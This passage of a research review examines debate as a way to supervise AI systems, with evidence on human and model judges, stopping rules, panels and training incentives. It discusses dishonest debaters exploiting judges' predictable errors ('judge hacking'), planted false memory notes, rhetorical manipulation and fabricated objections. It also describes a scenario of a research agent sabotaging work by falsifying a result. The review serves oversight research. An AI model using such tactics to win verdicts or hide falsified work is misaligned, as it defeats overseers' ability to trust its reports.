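Making a model argue against its own answer can also make it less accurate. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports that a base model gave up more correct answers when it faced its own counter-argument than when it was left alone. Having the model review its answer once didn't help, since the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases. This matters for prompts like one in *iMAD* (2025), which requires a model to argue against its own answer before confirming a final one. That prompt also requires a confidence score for each side, which could show when the objection is weak if the scores are accurate. The models that gained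 most in Debate-of-Thoughts had learned from debates that ended in the right answer, and this training may have kept them from yielding to bad objections.

### Letting the debaters see the contradiction

Some systems give debaters a shared store of notes from earlier conversations. When two notes conflict, the store usually keeps one, often the newer, and the debaters never learn about the conflict. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested whether debaters do better when they see both notes.

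One experiment used 122 questions about long conversations, with a false note planted for each. The false note contradicted a true one, named a plausible alternative, and was dated 30 days later, so a store that favored the newest note would select the false one. Three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b debated for two rounds before a judge answered. In one condition, the debaters received only the highest-ranked claim. In the other, they received all the competing claims, along with who wrote each one and how much support it had.

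The experimenters scored answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answer. Showing the contradiction raised the average score from 0.116 to 0.456 and reduced successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122. The outcome differed between the two conditions on 17 questions, and showing the contradiction gave the better result on 16 of them. If either condition were equally likely to do better on each of those questions, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000. Both conditions used almost the same number of tokens.

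The effect first looked much smaller, a gain of 0.084 on questions with a planted lie. The original settings limited how many notes the system could retrieve, and it missed about three quarters of the planted contradictions. A second dataset, built from Wikipedia paragraphs, showed a gain of 0.111 on questions where a contradiction reached the debaters, but no clear gain across the full sample. All the results come from one model. Giving the debaters the whole conversation was still more accurate, but used about 13 times as many tokens.

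Khan, Khalid and colleagues also tried to keep false notes out of the store with a filter that scored each new note partly by how well it connected to things the store already mentioned. Even after repairs, the filter rejected only 3 of the 122 lies. Every lie named something already in the store, but only 53% of the correct answers did, so the lies often looked better connected than the truth. Once the debaters could see contradictions, the filter made answers worse by marking true notes as outdated. A plausibility check would similarly miss ClashEval's subtle errors, such as a wrong year that fits everything else in the passage.

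The judges in the round-count experiment could already see both answers, and they still accepted many false passages. The difference may be that each of the conflicting notes had a documented writer and date, while the remembered answer was supported only by a debater's word. If so, a system should search for a second document whenever the remembered answer and the passage disagree, and give the judge both documents.

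### Stopping when the verdicts settle

A different kind of remedy aims to avoid wasted rounds. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had seven copies of a model judge the same question and revise their judgments after reading one another's. After each round, they counted how many of the seven were right on each question and fitted a curve to the distribution of those counts. They then measured the largest gap between the cumulative curves for successive rounds,

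D = max |F(this round) − F(previous round)|,

and ended the debate once D had been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, the rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most 1.03 points lower than with a ten-round limit. For example, on a test of instruction-following, the rule stopped Gemini 2.0 Flash's debates after five rounds, and accuracy was 81.3% instead of 81.8%.

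The rule as described requires an answer key, because it counts correct judges. It can help a developer choose a round limit for a whole dataset, using questions with known answers, but it can't help them decide when to end a live debate about an unknown fact.

Stable verdicts may also be wrong. On one dataset, the seven judges were usually either all right or all wrong by the second round. On a set of reasoning problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% by majority vote without a debate and 74.0% after debating. Stopping early shortened the debates on these problems but recovered none of the lost accuracy.

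When the judge's memory conflicts with a passage, such a rule would probably stop the debate too late to prevent the drift. Sonnet's overall accuracy changed by 8.3 points between one and three rounds of judged debate, and by 2.3 points between three and five. A rule that ends the debate once changes are small would take effect only after the first shift, when the judge was already accepting most passages. Overall accuracy would also understate the later change, because Sonnet gained two correct verdicts on true passages while it lost 16 on false ones.

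SR-DCR could have a real stopping rule if it ended each debate after, say, three identical rulings in a row. This rule would need no answer key and would save rounds on easy questions, but it would also change some answers. If a judge called the passage unreasonable three times in a row and would have reversed its ruling later, the debate would end with the passage rejected. That would be right for a false passage and wrong for a true one, so an experimenter would have to test the rule on both.

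## Whether debate can correct a wrong belief and spare a right one

Supervising an AI system through debate requires that honest argument can correct the judge's wrong beliefs and that dishonest argument cannot overturn its right ones. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy. A judge that never changes its mind keeps all its right beliefs, and on a question with two possible answers, a judge that always changes its mind corrects all its wrong ones.

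Let p be the share of questions on which the judge starts out right, r the share of its wrong beliefs that the debate corrects, and h the share of its right beliefs that the debate destroys. Then

accuracy after the debate = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r,

and the debate raises accuracy only if

r / h > p / (1 − p).

Debate makes a judge that starts out right half the time more accurate whenever r is larger than h. A judge that starts out right 85% of the time becomes more accurate only if r is more than 5.7 times h, because it has far more right beliefs to lose than wrong ones to correct. Debate with the same r and h can therefore help a judge that knows little and harm one that knows a lot.

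### What the theory assumes about judges' errors

When Irving and colleagues compare debate with complexity theory, they replace the human judge with a procedure that checks the last step of a debate without error. Real judges make mistakes, and how much harm these mistakes do depends on whether a debater can predict them.

If a judge picks the wrong side in 10% of debates, purely at random, an honest debater beats a dishonest one 90% of the time. Honesty remains the better strategy at any random error rate below 50%. Now suppose the judge is wrong about only 1% of claims, but always the same ones, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 100 claims. If the errors are scattered independently, the chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of those claims is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A debater that can identify such a claim can win with a false answer, even though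 the judge is right about 99% of claims.

Debaters may well be able to steer in this way. In many versions of debate, they repeatedly narrow the dispute to one sub-question, and the judge rules only on the last one. Researchers call exploiting a judge's predictable mistakes "judge hacking". Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that they show systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that they argue a judge must be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, had already proposed rating a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. That measure makes sense if training pushes debaters towards whatever persuades.

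Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The argument makes four claims:

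- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could win more by playing differently.
- At that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training after deployment stops that share from growing past a set limit.
- The company can tolerate errors at that rate.

The second claim depends heavily on the judge. Buhl and colleagues assume "good human input", meaning that people's judgements, or a model's simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge. They don't claim to have established this, but they make it more plausible by excluding questions of value and keeping to subjects where they expect people to be less systematically biased.

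Their reasoning about continued training also shows why systematic errors matter more than random ones. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system can be kept to the order of

ρk√T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the delay before the next retraining, and T is the number of time steps. Because the loss grows with the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks. But retraining can't remove an error that the judge itself keeps rewarding. The loss from such an error would grow in proportion to T, so the average would never shrink.

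Even if the judge were faultless, Buhl and colleagues would still have to rule out obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. If the honest debater can't find the flaw, it can't tell the judge about it.

### People who already held a belief

Two experiments asked people for their answers before the debate as well as after it, which makes it possible to estimate r and h.

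In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about Covid and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as one comparing cloth masks with surgical ones. They then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant for three rounds, and judged the claims again. Debaters and consultants could cite reference sources, and the consultant defended the right answer half the time.

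The human part of *Humans Correct Their Judgments* used less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that nobody had built a working supersonic aircraft. Each then chose between a true and a false statement about a detail of the subject. They chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy.

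The last two columns of the table follow from the published accuracies and the share of people who changed their answers.

| Participants | Format | Right before | Right after | Wrong beliefs corrected (r) | Right beliefs lost (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid, mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Covid, sceptics | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
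| | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |

Debate and consultancy corrected wrong beliefs at rates within a few points of each other. Debate did better overall because people gave up far fewer of their right beliefs. For the sceptics, the final difference between the two formats was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

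In the Covid results, participants who had only one consultant to advise them changed their minds 74.7% of the time when the consultant correctly contradicted them. When the consultant wrongly contradicted a correct belief, participants gave it up 50.7% of the time, and those with mainstream beliefs did so 60.5% of the time. People could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent, but hearing an opponent's reply protected them considerably more.

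Consultancy also raised people's average confidence on the science questions from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debates, confidence rose from 58 to 68, but accuracy rose too.

The correction rates are less encouraging, because more than half of the wrong beliefs survived in every group. Participants who began with a false general belief about a scientific subject improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. The debate result on science is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it comes from only 92 people, so the true rates could easily be some way from 35% and 11%.

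### When the judge is a model

People can't judge every debate, so models will probably have to do much of the judging. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues cite the pace, scale and opacity of AI systems' actions as reasons they are so hard to supervise.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* gave several models the same science debates. The table shows the results when the experimenters assigned the judges no beliefs. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

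| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = 0.044). Sonnet's fall narrowly misses the 5% level (p = 0.068).

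The paper's title contrasts humans with weaker models, but part of that contrast comes from their different starting accuracies. Sonnet lost 10.5% of its right answers, the same rate as the people who read debates. People began at 41% accuracy and gained 16 points overall, while Sonnet began at 85% and lost 6. If people had begun at 85% and kept the same rates of correction and loss, debate would have lowered their accuracy by about 4 points. Sonnet also accepted corrections less often than people did, though its 18% rate is uncertain because it had only 28 wrong answers to correct. GPT-5.2 is the better model for oversight here because it accepted 43% of corrections and lost almost none of its right answers.

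GPT-5.2 looked much worse once the experimenters wrote a general belief about the subject into its instructions. Its accuracy rose during the debate from 86.4% to 99.5% with a true belief, but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with a false one. Debate therefore pushed GPT-5.2 further towards the belief it started with, as it had with Sonnet. GPT-4o improved in both conditions, from 89.9% to 94.9% with a true belief and from 17.7% to 26.8% with a false one.

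Some of this may be role-play, since each judge had instructions both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

Consultancy had the opposite effect on Sonnet. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false, as if it gave more weight to its only adviser. Neither format met the needs of oversight, because debate did not correct Sonnet's errors and consultancy turned too many of its right answers into wrong ones.

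Smaller judges had a more basic problem, in that their verdicts depended on the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, with no assigned belief, chose the true statement 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Averaging over the two orders hides this bias and makes the judge look mediocre. A debater that could choose to go first would win most of its debates.

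Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges of Covid claims. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, about the same as people (70.1%). With a persona based on a participant's demographic details and Covid beliefs, GPT-4o reached 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also had access to the persona. Every kind of judge did better with debate than with consultancy. These figures only measure accuracy after the debate, so they don't separate judges that changed a wrong answer from those that already had the right one.

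### Panels of judges

If one judge has a weakness that debaters can exploit, several judges might cover for each other. Three judges who err independently and are each right 60% of the time will reach the right majority verdict

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figure is 35.2%. A vote amplifies whichever answer most judges already favour.

People's combined votes were more accurate after the science debates than before. The experimenters afterwards sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Discussion among the human judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

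When two of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief in their instructions, the majority vote was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. Going from three copies to seven brought no significant improvement, because extra copies with the same false belief only add votes for it.

Discussion slightly hurt panels of identical copies. In panels of three, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer gave it up only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the copies to agree cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these mixed panels also had different personas, so the improvement might come from the mix of models or the mix of personas.

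The practical advice for a developer would be to use different models and collect their votes separately. But this experiment did not test separate votes from mixed panels, and none of its debaters was trying to find a claim that the whole panel would misjudge.

### Persuasion that has nothing to do with the truth

The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues is relevant both to correcting wrong beliefs and to sparing right ones. They added their rhetorical tricks sometimes to the case against the real culprit and sometimes to the case against an innocent suspect. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward whichever side had the tricks.

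Rhetoric can therefore help an honest debater overturn a wrong belief or a dishonest debater overturn a right one. The experiment altered only one side at a time, so it doesn't show whether the effects would cancel out if both sides used the same tricks. The estimated effects of the four kinds of trick ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone, so the evidence supports a general effect but doesn't show which tricks work.

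Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had swayed an AI judge, so the average is probably larger than it would be for tricks picked at random. But their sample may be more relevant to debate training, which also selects for whatever wins.

The 88 readers who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers. They may have discounted the argument because they had spotted the manipulation, or spotted the manipulation because the argument hadn't convinced them. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that cover evidence, logic and replies to counterarguments, but they haven't tested any.

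### How far the round-count result carries over

Zhou and colleagues' judges failed both parts of the requirement. They kept many wrong memories after one round and usually gave up more of their right ones after three or five. The number of rounds does not affect which answer is true, so a verdict that depends on it contains the kind of predictable error that debate theory has to exclude. Sonnet did not get measurably better at telling true passages from false ones in the last two rounds. Prior knowledge also influences model judges outside debate, leading them to override reference answers when they grade.

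Buhl and colleagues' scenario for supervising powerful AI contains something similar to the census year in Lukhi. A research agent works in an isolated data centre and sends back a report, and then the developers reset the data centre. Suppose the agent has altered one result. A judge would have the report, which states the false figure, and its own expectations about what the experiment should have shown. A critic without the original logs could say little more than that the figure looked wrong. If the judge behaved like Zhou and colleagues' judges, small falsifications would be the most likely to survive a long debate.

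There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison. Debate is meant for debaters that know more than the judge, but in the round-count experiment the debaters and the judge were all the same model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* cites a finding from Kenton's 2024 study that, without hidden evidence, debate can lower accuracy when the judge is the same model as the debaters or much weaker. By that finding, Zhou and colleagues tested debate under conditions where it was already known to do badly. Their debaters also lacked the debate training that has since made a model's gains in mathematics last longer.

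The biggest difference is that nobody in those debates could look anything up. To prevent such disputes in mathematics, Kenton and colleagues told their judge to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, partly because the solver might cite results that don't exist. This stops a debater from winning by citing an authority the judge can't check. Under the same rule, the judge in the Lukhi case would have to disregard both the passage and the remembered date, and would have no basis for a verdict. In practice someone would look for the census. The round-count result describes how judges behave when argument can't add new evidence, a situation that designers of a good debate would try to avoid.

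Other experiments also suggest that the direction of the drift depends on the set-up. The science debates also lasted three rounds, but they had no passage contradicting the false belief assigned to Claude Sonnet 4, and the model became more committed to it. Three rounds of argument alone evidently aren't enough to make a model judge abandon what it believes, and the passage in Zhou and colleagues' debates probably caused much of the drift there.

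Human judges can also make mistakes when debates are short. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, human judges could decide when to end the debate, and stopping too early was a central reason for their mistakes. Some stopped after a single round, and others immediately after changing their minds. The paper proposed requiring at least one more round in both situations. A developer who cut debates to one round to guard against false documents could bring this problem back.

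The 2025 figures are better used as a reason to test a judge at several debate lengths than as a source for a safe number of rounds. The tests would include cases where the judge's initial belief is right and cases where it is wrong, with the same debaters and sources of evidence the judge will have in use.

### What each error would do as a training reward

When developers use verdicts to train a model, a wrong verdict makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour that won.

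If the judge approves a wrong answer, the model receives a reward for it. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more serious error for training, and it was also the more common one in their experiment. Approvals of wrong answers made up at least 70% of the judges' mistakes in 14 of the 20 combinations they examined. The harm grows when a model tries many answers to a question, because once it finds one kind of wrong answer that reliably passes, training will lead it to produce that kind more often.

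If the judge rejects a right answer, the model loses a reward it deserved. Random rejections mostly slow training down, but if they follow the judge's own beliefs, as they seem to have done after one round, the model learns to give the answer the judge already believes. It will then look accurate wherever the judge is right, but training will remove the corrections that debate was supposed to provide where the judge is wrong. A critic also gets a reward if its fabricated objection leads the judge to reject a right answer. In Elasky and colleagues' programming debates, between 3.0% and 10.7% of cases contained a fabricated objection, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% in the logic puzzles.

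The acceptance rates from the round-count experiment give a rough idea of these incentives. Suppose a debater could choose which answer to defend and received a reward of 1 for a win. When the passage is right, defending it wins with probability a. When the passage is wrong, defending it wins with probability b. Honesty is the better strategy in both situations only if

a > ½ and b < ½.

For Claude Sonnet 3.7, a was about 0.27 after one round, so a debater would have done better to defend a wrong memory against a correct passage. After three rounds, a was 0.97 and b was 0.37, so honesty was the better strategy whether the passage was correct or false. After five rounds, b had risen to 0.48, so honesty had hardly any advantage when the passage was false.

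One case was much worse than that average. Sonnet could answer 30 of the 60 questions at offset 20 from memory, but the Sonnet judge reached only 2 right verdicts after five rounds. If every lost answer counts as a win for the passage, b was 0.93 for these subtle errors. A debater in training could learn to use such errors without knowing why they work, as long as it tried them often enough to be rewarded.

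Developers could limit the damage by training only on verdicts that the judge was confident about. This might work with human judges, whose verdicts in the science debates were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when they gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But it could backfire with model judges. Those with a false belief in their instructions were less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly, so the filter would tend to discard their corrections and keep their errors.
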